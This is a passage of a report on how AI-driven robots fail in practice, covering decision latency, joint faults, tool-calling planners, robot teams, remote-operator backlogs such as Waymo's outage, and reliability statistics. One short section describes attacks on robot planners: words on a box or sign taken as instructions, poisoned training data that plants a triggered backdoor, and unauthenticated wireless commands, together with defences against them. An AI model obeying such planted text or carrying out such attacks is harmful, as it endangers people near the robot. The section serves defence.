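General-purpose language models can take much longer to decide than VLAs. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-SAFE*, measured the consequences in a simulated city. Eight VLMs each guided an agent along 36 routes with pedestrians, vehicles, slippery patches and traffic signals. In one version the simulator paused while the model decided, and in the other everything kept moving:

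| Busiest streets, 288 runs per version | World paused | World moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run while deciding | 0 | 34.3 |
| Collisions per run while acting | 3.3 | 6.4 |

A test that counted only arrivals would have missed the problem. About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while the robot stood still, waiting for the model's decision. Collisions during movement also nearly doubled, as one would expect if a path that was clear in the image was blocked by the time the robot moved.

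On average, the models took between 4.9 and 40.4 seconds per decision. Raising the reasoning effort from the default to a high setting slightly reduced collisions while acting, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but increased collisions while deciding from 34.3 to 56.1. The planners in the previous section benefited from extra reasoning, but they worked at tables where little moved by itself.

The collision counts need some caution because the simulator can count one long contact several times. The 34 collisions may not be 34 separate accidents. The instructions also differed between the versions, telling the models whether the simulation would pause while they responded. No system faster than the VLM could intervene, so the results don't show how a robot with separate collision avoidance would do.

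Training for the delay can help. Xu, Ren and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on recorded runs in which every decision took three seconds. In new parts of the simulated city, it had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, compared with 17.8 for the same model without this training. Even the lower rate would be far too high on a real pavement.

### Friction, backlash, wear and payload

A command that arrives on time can still produce the wrong movement. Friction in a joint is greatest near zero speed, so a small command may barely move it. Gears also have backlash, or play between their teeth, so when the motor reverses, it turns a little before the joint follows. With 0.2 degrees of backlash at the shoulder, a hand 80 centimetres away can be off by about 3 millimetres. Joints also bend slightly under load, and a heavy object pulls the arm down if the controller doesn't allow for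 its weight. Wear tends to increase friction, backlash and bending.

These errors aren't like the random noise that researchers often add to a robot's commands. They depend on the arm's pose and on how it has just moved, so they can push the hand the same way again and again. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, built a simulated benchmark called RoboStress to reproduce them. It runs the LIBERO tasks with faults in the individual joints. Here are five of its seven scenarios, with π0.5 as the policy:

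| Condition | π0.5 | Trained on disturbances | Self-compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 97.0% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Heavy payload | 44.1% | 38.9% | 56.8% |
| Friction rising with temperature | 54.1% | 55.9% | 60.5% |
| Backlash rising with temperature | 83.4% | 83.1% | 84.8% |
| Worn gears | 33.2% | 40.2% | 41.8% |
| Worn gears and bearings, all joints | 29.5% | 33.8% | 38.6% |
| Average of all seven faults | 49.1% | 49.8% | 56.6% |

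The middle column gives results for Guo and colleagues' method, which clearly helped against the 17 disturbances in their own tests but made almost no difference on average here. The researchers chose how severe each fault should be, so the scores don't measure how often a worn robot fails in practice.

The self-compensating VLA learns from the difference between the commanded and measured movement:

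new target = command − (measured movement − command)

If the VLA commands 10 millimetres and the hand moves 7, the new target is 13. The method then adjusts a small set of added weights so that the VLA gives a larger command in similar situations. Nobody has to label the run or identify the fault.

On its own, the rule could overshoot. If the hand always stops 3 millimetres short, a command of 13 produces the intended 10, but the 3-millimetre gap between the command and the result would still raise the next target to 16. The training therefore uses small updates and penalises weights that move far from their starting values.

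On two real arms, the gains were much larger than in simulation. One arm was new and the other had been in use for a year. Each policy made 25 attempts at each of four tasks, three with a bowl and one with a drawer:

| Arm and policy | Before | With self-compensation |
|---|---|---|
| New arm, π0.5 | 43% | 76% |
| New arm, π0 | 40% | 72% |
| Year-old arm, π0.5 | 43% | 74% |
| Year-old arm, π0 | 38% | 71% |

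Each figure comes from 100 runs, so gains of more than 30 points are very unlikely to be chance. Self-compensation also beat a standard control technique that estimates the error and corrects each command. On one task, the standard technique raised success from 48% to 56%, while self-compensation reached 84%.

It is less clear why the gain was so much larger than the 7.5 points for π0.5 in simulation. The real arms received target joint positions, while the simulated ones received changes in hand position, so realism wasn't the only difference between the tests. Wear doesn't seem to be the main reason. On the researchers' normalised scale, the mismatch between command and movement averaged 33% on the new arm and 35% on the older one, so most of the mismatch was there from the start.

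The method can correct only errors that the arm's own sensors measure. If the joints reach the right angles but the bowl slips in the fingers, the measured error is zero.

### Mistakes in the connections between the parts

Some failures that look like bad hardware or a weak model come from how engineers connect the parts. In *Vision-Language-Action Models: Experimental Insights from a Real-World UR5 Platform*, Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) used OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT to control a UR5e, a common industrial arm. OpenVLA ran on a remote server and produced about three actions a second, so the network added relatively little to the delay.

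On recorded images, OpenVLA predicted paths that had roughly the right shape but were 30–40% too short. The researchers attribute this to rounding movements to 256 levels, which seems doubtful because the rounding errors are tiny and don't consistently shorten a movement. A mismatch in how the software scales the actions seems a more natural explanation, although the researchers say they used the dataset's own scaling values.

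On the real arm, the model without fine-tuning moved in one direction and then stalled, wherever the objects were. After fine-tuning, OpenVLA-OFT made plausible predictions for single steps but drifted when each prediction built on the last. A much simpler network trained on the same data drifted less, so the data alone can't explain the drift.

Hochedel and Lalonde draw several practical lessons about keeping data consistent. Movements have to use the same coordinate frame in training and on the robot. A command to move ten centimetres forward relative to the base moves the arm ten centimetres sideways if the controller applies it relative to a hand turned by 90 degrees. Images need the same cropping and resizing in both places, and the controller has to convert the model's outputs back to the right physical units. Images and joint readings must match in time. If they are recorded 200 milliseconds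 apart while the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, they differ by 10 centimetres. The policy learns that error, and a faster computer won't remove it.

The study reports no success rates and didn't correct these possible faults one at a time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its clearest lesson is that high training accuracy can be misleading. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA, its accuracy on the training actions quickly reached 100%, and training looked much the same when they replaced the camera images with black ones.

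## What happens when robots depend on outside tools, other robots and remote operators?

Engineers can fix a wrong coordinate frame or a badly cropped image because both are inside a system they built. A robot may also rely on sources outside that system, such as a map service, another robot or a remote operator. Each can send information that the robot's own cameras can't confirm, and the robot may act on it immediately.

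### How a planner calls tools while the robot moves

Gemini Robotics ER 2 acts by calling tools, such as a VLA. Google's developer guide, *Robotics with streaming*, explains how to set them up on a working robot. The developer writes a declaration for each thing the robot can do, with a name, a plain-language description and the required inputs. The sample declaration for driving, "navigate", takes the name of a place. According to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, the standard version of the model can also search the web, look places up in Google Maps and run code. The streaming version, which handles live input, can search the web but cannot use Maps or run code.

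During a job, a program on the robot keeps a connection to the model open and sends it images, sound and text. When the model selects a tool, it returns the tool's name and input values. The robot's program runs the tool and sends back a result, which the model uses to choose the next step.

Developers have to mark physical actions as "blocking", so that the planner waits for the result before it chooses another step. Otherwise it might issue "pick up the can" while the robot was still driving to the table. But a planner that only waited would miss a can that fell during the drive. Google therefore recommends a "heartbeat", in which the program sends the planner the latest image once a second, with a short text telling it to check the scene. The text is needed because new video frames alone don't trigger a response. The planner then has to choose explicitly what to do, such as let the current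 step continue, issue the next one or end the job.

One image a second is enough to detect a dropped can but not to prevent a collision, since a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels half a metre between images. The planner also depends on the result the robot's program returns. As in the tutorial with the mock robot, Google's sample code returns "success" every time until developers add real checks.

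### From a wrong answer to a wrong movement

Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, give sorting objects as an example task for an earlier version of this planner, which could also call Google Search. Suppose the objects are household rubbish, and the search returns the recycling rules for the next town. The planner issues "put the carton in the blue bin", the VLA does so, and the success detector correctly reports that the carton is there. None of the checks reveals the mistake, because every part after the search has worked.

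If a tool wrongly reports that a task is done, the planner may leave out a step that is still needed. For example, if a smart plug reports that a heater is off when it is on, the planner may not send a robot to switch it off. An outdated map more often wastes time, because the robot drives to a shelf and the box it was sent to get is gone. The error does more harm if someone has put a similar box there, because the robot may take the wrong one.

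Yang, Teotia and colleagues (2026), in *IndoorR2X*, measured some of these effects in simulated homes. Three robots did household jobs under one planner, GPT-4.1, with fixed cameras covering about half of each home. A vision-language model turned the video into written reports, and a central program combined these with the robots' own observations in a shared record. The researchers then delayed the camera reports by a number of steps:

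| Camera reports | Success | Total distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 92% | 88 m |
| 5 steps late | 90% | 95 m |
| 10 steps late | 87% | 101 m |
| No cameras | 92% | 99 m |

When the camera reports arrived ten steps late, the robots did slightly worse than with no cameras. The differences in success are small enough to be due to chance, but the robots travelled farther with each increase in delay, as they would if the planner sent them to places that objects had already left.

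False reports lowered success more than missing ones. When the cameras missed every object, success stayed at 92% because the robots searched the rooms themselves. When the researchers had the system report the wrong state for some devices, such as "off" for one that was on, success fell steadily as the share of false reports rose. A false report can make the planner skip something the next step requires.

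A chatbot that gives the wrong recycling rule can correct it in its next message, and the error has no physical effect unless someone has acted on it. A robot that has put a carton in the blue bin by mistake has to take it out and put it in another bin. If each of those movements works 90% of the time, the correction works 81% of the time, provided that something detects the error. Some actions can't be undone, such as slicing food, which Yang and colleagues' simulated robots can do. The shared record also changes after every action reported as successful, so the planner bases later steps for every robot on the mistake.

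### Sharing a map and dividing the work

ER 2 can also pass messages between robots. Google's guide describes this as another tool that speaks a message aloud and delivers it to the user or to a named robot. Parada announced in July that different types of robot could now work together on jobs that one could not do alone, but gave no success rates. Yang and colleagues' physical test was also a demonstration, in which two wheeled robots used a pair of web cameras to find a shopping bag and another robot in rooms they couldn't see into. Almost all the controlled evidence on robot teams comes from simulation.

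In IndoorR2X, the planner writes its plan as a graph showing which steps have to wait for others. Any idle robot with the right abilities can start a step once the steps it depends on are complete. If a step fails, the system stops only the robots whose work depends on it, and the others keep working while the planner revises the plan.

The three robots did much better when they shared a map. Without a shared map or fixed cameras, they succeeded 66% of the time and travelled 137 metres in total, because they searched the same rooms and got in one another's way. Adding the shared map raised success to 92% and cut the distance to 99 metres. But the planner had to be capable enough to use the map. With both the map and the cameras, success was 92% under GPT-4.1, 64% under a model with 27 billion parameters and 6% under one with 8 billion.

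Yang and colleagues also varied the team from two robots to six. Success stayed above 90% for teams of up to five, but the total distance and number of actions grew with the team. The robots blocked one another in narrow rooms, the planner switched jobs between them more often, and its input got longer with each robot added. So on these tasks extra robots mostly added work. They may still have saved time, since five robots can travel further in total and finish sooner, but the study reports no completion times.

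More robots can help when they bring different abilities. *DynaHMRC* (2026) tested teams of robots that each run their own language model and agree on the work by exchanging messages. With GPT-4o as the model, teams with two types of robot succeeded 28% of the time and teams with four types 56% in the hardest version of a task that involved finding objects and packing them in a tray. These rates match 5/18 and 5/9, which suggests few runs. A conventional search program, which received every robot's observations and tried combinations of their moves, succeeded 100% of the time with two types and 0% with four. Each extra robot multiplies the combinations such a program has to check, while a language model can discard most of them as pointless.

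Coordination problems can reduce efficiency even among software agents, which have no bodies and share no narrow rooms. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled the size of groups of software agents from 10 to 20 and measured how efficiently they turned one another's information into finished tasks. Most groups completed more tasks in total, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%. The agents fell behind on answering requests and handing in completed work.

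### Keeping track of who is doing what

A planner for several robots has to track which ones are busy, which have failed and which have unfinished work to return to. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 12 kinds of simulated job, such as sorting, making coffee and delivering items. The planner receives structured text about the scene and issues commands such as "take" or "put", which a conventional program carries out, so the scores reflect planning rather than vision or grip.

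The researchers compared 34 single-robot jobs with 35 that needed two or three robots, without any planned failures or interruptions. Qwen3-4B is a small open model, which they had fine-tuned on examples of correct decisions from most of these kinds of job:

| Planner | One robot | Two or three robots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 67.6% | 11.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.8% | 0% |

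The first two planners look nearly equal with one robot, so a developer who tested only that case might choose the small model, which is much cheaper to run. The jobs differ between the two columns, so the small model's drop isn't purely an effect of team size. But GPT-6.1 Sol did just as well on the team jobs, so they probably weren't much harder. After adjusting for job length, the small model's drop was 57 points.

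In the multi-robot runs, it gave a robot a command that didn't fit the current situation in about 2% of the calls that could be checked, compared with 0.09% for GPT-6.1 Sol. If a job takes 50 such calls and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 64% at the 2% rate and about 4% at the 0.09% rate.

Interruptions were harder for the models to handle. Bernat and colleagues had some users interrupt with a more urgent request, so one robot had to stop, do something else and later resume. The small model reassigned or cancelled the wrong robots in 22 of 27 such decisions and successfully resumed suspended work in none of 12 opportunities. GPT-6.1 Sol made no wrong reassignments but resumed successfully in only 12 of 21 cases. A robot that doesn't resume a suspended delivery produces no error message, so another robot may wait for the item indefinitely.

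The study also tested ER 2, but not in the comparison of one robot with several. ER 2 succeeded less often as jobs got longer, and user interruptions lowered its success more than failed skills or undetected objects did. Across all the models in this part of the study, more than 60% of failures ended with the planner either writing a message when it should have issued a command or making no progress until time ran out.

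Robots can also fail because they have to wait for each other. If a step needs every robot to be ready, and each has an independent 10% chance of being late, the step is late 27% of the time with three robots and 41% with five. Two robots can also block each other permanently. For example, one might hold a tray while waiting for the counter to be cleared, while the other can't clear the plates from the counter without that tray. IndoorR2X's central program checks for such stalls when no event arrives for a while, and then asks the planner for a new plan.

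### When every robot asks for help at once

A planner that can't resolve a problem can ask a person for help, and Google's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests whether it does so when it should. The person still has to be free to answer. Robotaxis are the best-documented case of what happens when helpers aren't available. Many robotaxis share a small group of human helpers, as large fleets of robot arms or humanoids probably will.

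Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car can send a question to a remote agent, and the car's software can use or reject the answer. The agents don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. That ratio works if cars need help rarely and at different times.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service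 and directed the cars to pull over.

Its account doesn't include the number of stalled cars, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported it in a summary of a March 2026 city hearing. More than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

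A team of remote agents that is large enough on an ordinary day can be far too small when one event affects every car. Suppose 1,500 cars each send one request within a few minutes, and 70 agents take 30 seconds over each. The agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits roughly 11 minutes. If the scene is confusing and each request takes two minutes, the wait is 43 minutes. These figures are only an illustration, because Waymo hasn't published its staffing or the number of requests for that day, and at the hearing it declined to give the ratio of operators to vehicles.

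When all the robots run the same software, a situation that makes one of them ask for help will make the others ask too. The usual way of planning for help doesn't account for this, because it assumes that requests are independent. Hiring enough staff for the worst day is expensive, since most of them would have little to do on other days.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. That distinction seems too sharp, because the rule for when a car asks for help is itself software. Waymo had set the rule cautiously when its fleet was small, and its main remedy was to change it. The cars now receive information about regional power cuts so that they can ask for help less often at junctions where the traffic lights are out.

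Stalled cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, staff may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. A staff member who answers requests in the order they arrive could spend time on a car that other cars are still blocking.

### When the operator is wrong

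When a robot sends remote operators fewer questions, they have fewer chances to catch its mistakes, but an operator can also introduce a mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport-accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

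There was no crash, and five human drivers passed the same bus. But the car had already responded correctly before requesting remote help. Waymo describes the car's ability to reject bad advice as a safeguard, but it didn't prevent the error. The investigation is still open, so it isn't clear why the agent answered as they did or how the software evaluated the answer.

A person's confirmation improves safety only if the person is right more often than the machine in the cases where the machine asks. Suppose a car is right in 90% of those cases and a remote agent in 99%. If the car always follows the agent, errors fall from 10% to 1%. But if the agent is rushed because of a backlog and is right only 85% of the time, errors rise from 10% to 15%.

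Outsiders can't check either number. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports on letters to seven self-driving companies. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Several said a car that loses its connection stops safely, for example by pulling over. This is sensible for one car, but a network failure could stop a whole fleet at once, as the power cut did. Missy Cummings, who directs an autonomy centre at George Mason University, said the incident showed that companies' use of remote assistance needs to be regulated (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

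### Remote help in the home

The robot company 1X uses remote operators for jobs that NEO, its humanoid for homes, hasn't learned. The owner can book a session in what 1X calls Expert Mode, in which an employee steers the robot through the job remotely.

According to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the employee who controls the robot works in the United States, wears a virtual-reality headset and receives video from two cameras in the robot's head. The owner must schedule the session and admit the operator by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. The owner can mark rooms as off limits, and 1X promises to blur people in the video. The recordings also train the model, so the robot should need less help with a similar job next time.

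At first, human operators may do much of a robot's work. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, the Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO in October 2025, and an operator controlled every task. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, has said NEO will do most tasks on its own during 2026, though not very well at first. OODA Loop reports that 1X planned deliveries by December 2026 but hadn't specified which functions would work without an operator.

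Booking sessions avoids a backlog like Waymo's, because 1X can spread them over the day and refuse a booking when nobody is free. But each session occupies one operator completely. If 1,000 owners each book two hours a week, 1X needs 2,000 hours of steering a week, or 50 people working 40 hours a week each. A booked session also doesn't help with a surprise, such as a glass that NEO drops while the owner is out.

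Steering a robot remotely requires a continuous connection, which Waymo's question-and-answer system does not. SlashGear mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera in December after its operator apparently disconnected. A home robot needs to be able to stand still, or put down what it is holding, on its own when the operator's commands stop.

### Deliberately false information

Someone can also feed a robot false information on purpose. A planner like ER 2 processes the user's request and the camera images in the same model, so it might treat words printed on a box or a sign as an instruction. The VLA would then carry out the resulting command as it would any other. Tampered training data can produce a policy that passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when a particular object or phrase appears. If a robot accepts wireless commands without verifying the sender, anyone within range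 can move it or use it to reach other robots.

Developers can reduce these risks by programming robots to accept instructions only from verified users and to treat text in images as part of the scene rather than as instructions. Developers can also record where training data came from, require authentication on every wireless link, and keep limits on speed, force and location in a separate program that the planner can't change.

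The false device reports in IndoorR2X give some indication of the damage an attacker could do, since a planner that acts on a false report makes the same mistake whether it came from a poor camera or an attacker. Yang and colleagues recommend sending a robot to check a report before the planner relies on it. In their tests, robots without any camera reports travelled about an eighth further than robots with current ones, so checking some reports should add less travel than that.

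## How often do these robots succeed, in tests and in paid work?

A robot that completes a task 20 times out of 20 may still fail one time in seven. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Twenty straight successes rule out only failure rates above 14%. For longer runs, the limit is close to 3/n:

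| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, with 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 20 | 14% | 139 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

At 1,000 operations a day, a robot with a 99% success rate fails ten times, while one with a 99.9% success rate fails once. If someone needs five minutes to sort out each failure, the higher success rate cuts that work from 50 minutes a day to five minutes.

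A test that requires 3,000 successes in a row is also hard to pass. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99.9% would pass only 5% of the time, and one at 99.99% about 74% of the time. A developer who allows for one failure needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim of at least 99.9% success. Laboratory tests often run each task only 10 to 50 times, which is far too few to show that a robot can work alone.

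### The person who sets up the trial

The formula assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the robot will face. In tests on a real robot, a person sets out the objects before each run, and how they do this can change the result.

In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe an online service that lets developers test their models on ten real robots. In their experience, the measured success rate for the same model, task and objects could range from 0% to 100%. To find out how much the testers mattered, they had three groups of people run two tasks. The first group had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to reproduce the same arrangements. The second had only read the instructions, and their results were less stable than the first group's. The third had developed the models, had a strong incentive to score well, and got the best results. These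 developers noticed where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting the box there, although their placements looked random.

RoboChallenge now has testers match each scene to an overlaid photograph, as Toyota's team did. This makes results much easier to repeat but limits the test to a fixed set of arrangements.

### RoboChallenge after a year

The service's first benchmark, Table30, has 30 jobs on or around a table, such as stacking bowls, folding a dishcloth and plugging in a network cable. Each model gets ten runs per job. Developers receive up to 1,000 demonstrations of each job for fine-tuning. In the first results, from 2025, the best model, π0.5, succeeded in about 43% of runs.

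That average combines very different results. π0.5 succeeded in all ten runs of each of three jobs and in none of the runs of seven others. Even for a job with ten successes in ten runs, the true failure rate could still be 26%. π0.5 often completed much of a job before failing. When it had to put three books in their places on a shelf, it earned 60 of the 100 available progress points but never finished.

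Averaged over the five models in the first results, the success rate was 42% on simple pick-and-place jobs, 8% on jobs with soft materials such as cloth, and 5% on jobs where the same image can appear at different stages, such as before and after the robot has pressed a button. All the models worked from single images, so they could not distinguish such stages.

The 43% also comes from 30 copies of the pretrained model π0.5, each fine-tuned for one job, rather than from one general-purpose robot. When one copy had to do all the jobs for a given type of robot, the success rate fell to about 18%. That copy was trained on only about 50 demonstrations of each job, so the drop may be due to the smaller amount of data per job as well as to combining the jobs in one model.

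The top score has risen quickly since then. Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026) reports that Spirit v1.5, from the Hangzhou company Spirit AI, led in January with 50.33%. In April, *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported that a single general model had beaten π0.5 by 20%. By mid-November the best success rate was close to 70%, according to *榜单之外* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The failure rate has therefore roughly halved in a year.

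It is less clear how much of this would carry over to other jobs. The 30 jobs are public and don't change, so developers can work on exactly the skills the test requires. Yakefu and colleagues reported no sign of models overfitting to the reference arrangements, but only five entries existed at the time. Developers also run their models on their own computers and send commands to the robot over the internet, so the organisers can't check which model is running or whether a person is steering.

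智东西 describes a contest that tested how well outsiders can adapt somebody else's model, which the leaderboard doesn't measure. Fifteen finalist teams received the same open VLA, the same type of two-armed robot and 48 hours. The organisers supplied 647 demonstrations, but the fruit-picking task included items that none of them covered, such as starfruit, so teams had to record their own. One team added more than a hundred demonstrations and still didn't beat its first-round score, because the new recordings didn't match the test well. A published success rate partly reflects the skill of the people who fine-tuned the model, and a customer may not have people with that skill.

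### 4,284 runs and no overall success rate

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm, but each picked the scene and wrote the instruction. They ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, scored each from 0 to 100 for progress, and chose the one they preferred. They made 612 such comparisons among seven policies. To check the method, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs.

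The ranking from paired comparisons matched the full results better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The free choice of tasks seems to have helped, since a handful of standard tasks is a poor measure of a policy that is supposed to work anywhere.

But a ranking isn't a measure of reliability. In the model that Atreya and colleagues fit to the preferences, policy A wins a comparison when it solves the task and policy B doesn't. For one task, with success rates a and b, that has probability

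P(A wins) = a(1 − b)

If A succeeds 2% of the time and B 1%, A wins 1.98% of comparisons and B wins 0.98%. The results are the same if A succeeds 99% of the time and B 98%. Wins and losses alone therefore can't distinguish the nearly useless pair from the nearly perfect one. The progress scores can, but an average progress score depends on how hard the evaluators made the tasks.

In these runs, the policies worked fairly well under new lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, and they were most reliable at picking up, pushing and simple opening or closing. They did worse with cloth, tools and instructions in several steps, and sometimes froze. Soft materials were also very difficult in RoboChallenge, which used other robots and fixed tasks, so the difficulty with soft materials is probably not limited to one laboratory.

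The evaluators' comments also describe differences that a count of successes can miss. In one comparison, both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed, but one dropped it early and had to pick it up again. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't agree with the progress scores.

RoboArena relies on volunteers, who earn tests of their own policies by evaluating other people's. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post on these benchmarks, reports that some teams often didn't complete their assigned evaluations. Even with blind testing, this can bias a ranking if the comparisons they abandoned differ from the ones they finished.

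### Beating a challenge half the time

A roboticist set household challenges, sometimes called the Robot Olympics, that were meant to be too hard for current robots. They included turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. He expected these tasks to need a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robot did them with cameras alone, after people had steered it through each task many times. *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Scientific American's interview with the roboticist, presents the challenges as beaten within months.

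*Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the company's success rate across the tasks averaged about 52% (Rivière and Denain, 2026). A robot can meet a challenge with one successful run on camera and still fail about half the time, and a householder would care more about how often it fails.

Rivière and Denain add that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key. In the videos it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. But Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of new data for most of the tasks. The 52% success rate is impressive evidence of how fast a pretrained model can pick up an awkward new skill, but it is too low to rely on for getting through a front door.

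Google DeepMind reports widely different results for Gemini Robotics 2 on tasks that sound similar, with 89.6% on precise insertion but 36% on screwing in a light bulb. One plausible reason is that a bulb has to go in straight and then turn several times, often with a new grip for each turn, and each extra movement can fail.

A robot's success rate can depend as much on how objects are arranged at the start as on the task itself. In an earlier Google DeepMind project, a robot that laced shoes succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time on a messy version after 3,000. A company's average success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks it chose and how tidy the starting arrangements were.

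### How long can a robot run before someone has to help?

In all these tests, a person resets the scene after each run. A working robot starts each cycle from wherever the last one ended, with objects pushed into corners and its own arm slightly out of place. Tommoro Robotics (2026), in *Habilis-β*, argues that policies with good single-trial scores can deteriorate quickly under repetition, and proposes two other measures:

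tasks per hour = successful tasks / hours of running

mean time between interventions = running time / number of interventions

The company tested its model, Habilis-β, against two public VLAs in a packing job. A humanoid had to take one object from each of two bins of jumbled small items and drop both into an open box passing on a conveyor. Each policy ran for an hour. "New data" in the table means two kinds of recordings that the company added. In one, operators handled objects with no set task. In the other, they repeated the same job without a reset, so the recordings include the untidy transition from one cycle to the next.

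| Policy | Tasks per hour | Success rate | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary data | 19 | 19.6% | 46 seconds |
| GR00T N1.5, ordinary data | 33 | 33.0% | 54 seconds |
| GR00T N1.5, new data | 63 | 57.7% | 78 seconds |
| π0.5, new data | 79 | 67.5% | 95 seconds |
| Habilis-β, new data | 124 | 82.7% | 137 seconds |

The company's headline comparison is between the first and last rows, where the time between interventions roughly triples. When the competitor gets the same kind of data, the gain is about 45%. π0.5 went twice as long between interventions after training on recordings of repeated work. This may be the more useful finding, because the improvement is available to anyone with the same VLA.

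Even the best result means 26 interventions an hour, too many for a robot that should run unattended. Habilis-β made about 150 attempts in an hour. At that pace, a 99% success rate would mean one intervention every 40 minutes, and 99.9% would mean one every six hours and 40 minutes, or roughly one per shift.

These numbers depend on what counts as an intervention. In this test, every attempt that ran past a time limit counted, even if the robot might have finished a few seconds later. Staff also reshuffled the bins after five failures in a row, and refilled them if they were nearly empty and the robot had failed three times in a row. Those rules are reasonable, but a company using different rules could report a very different time for the same robot.

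A faster robot can also look less reliable when reliability is measured by the time between interventions. In simulation, Tommoro trained one version of Habilis-β on recordings that it had sped up wherever the arm moved through empty space. The robot's output rose from about 250 tasks an hour to 573, and its success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%. Yet the time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39, because the robot made many more attempts in the same time and so failed sooner. A factory manager would probably prefer the fast version if failures are quick to fix, and the slow one if each failure stops the line.

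DYNA Robotics, which makes robots that fold laundry, reports a much longer run. According to Rivière and Denain, the robot worked continuously for 24 hours and folded more than 850 napkins, with a 99.4% success rate and no human interventions. That rate implies about five failures, none of which led a person to intervene. The robot presumably left each badly folded napkin behind and went on to the next one. With five failures in 850 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.4%.

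The reported speed is harder to interpret. Folding 850 napkins in 24 hours means one every 102 seconds, yet the company puts the robot at about 60% of human speed. Those figures imply that a person would need about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate or the robot spent part of the day waiting.

Figure has released an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid robot sorting packages on a conveyor. The robot handled boxes quickly, spread soft mailers flat, and turned each package so that a scanner could read its barcode. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, which would mean 50 mishandled packages in every 1,000. Rivière and Denain judged the robot to be about four times slower than an average worker, and saw it struggle occasionally but recover without long stoppages. The video is much better evidence than a short edited clip, but it showed only a few types of package.

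### What companies report from paid work

Reported success rates are much higher where somebody is paying for the result:

| Work | Reported result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed items and unloading boxes in warehouses | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Interviews with roboticists |
| Folding towels for ten businesses | Over 200,000 in three months, 99% acceptable | DYNA Robotics, the seller |
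| Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99%, at human speed | CATL, the battery maker that uses the robots |
| Handling parts in a BMW car plant | Over 90,000 parts in ten months | BMW and Figure, the seller |
| Sorting parcels | 1,911 an hour in a live demonstration | X Square Robot, the seller |

None of these figures is an independent measurement, and they don't all measure the same thing. The warehouse figure comes from Rivière and Denain's interviews. Interviews are a sensible source when owners don't publish data, but "over 99%, possibly 99.9%" covers failure rates from just under 1% down to 0.1%, a tenfold difference. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows items, calls for a person when it can't handle something. Its success rate could be above or below 99%, depending on whether those calls count as failures.

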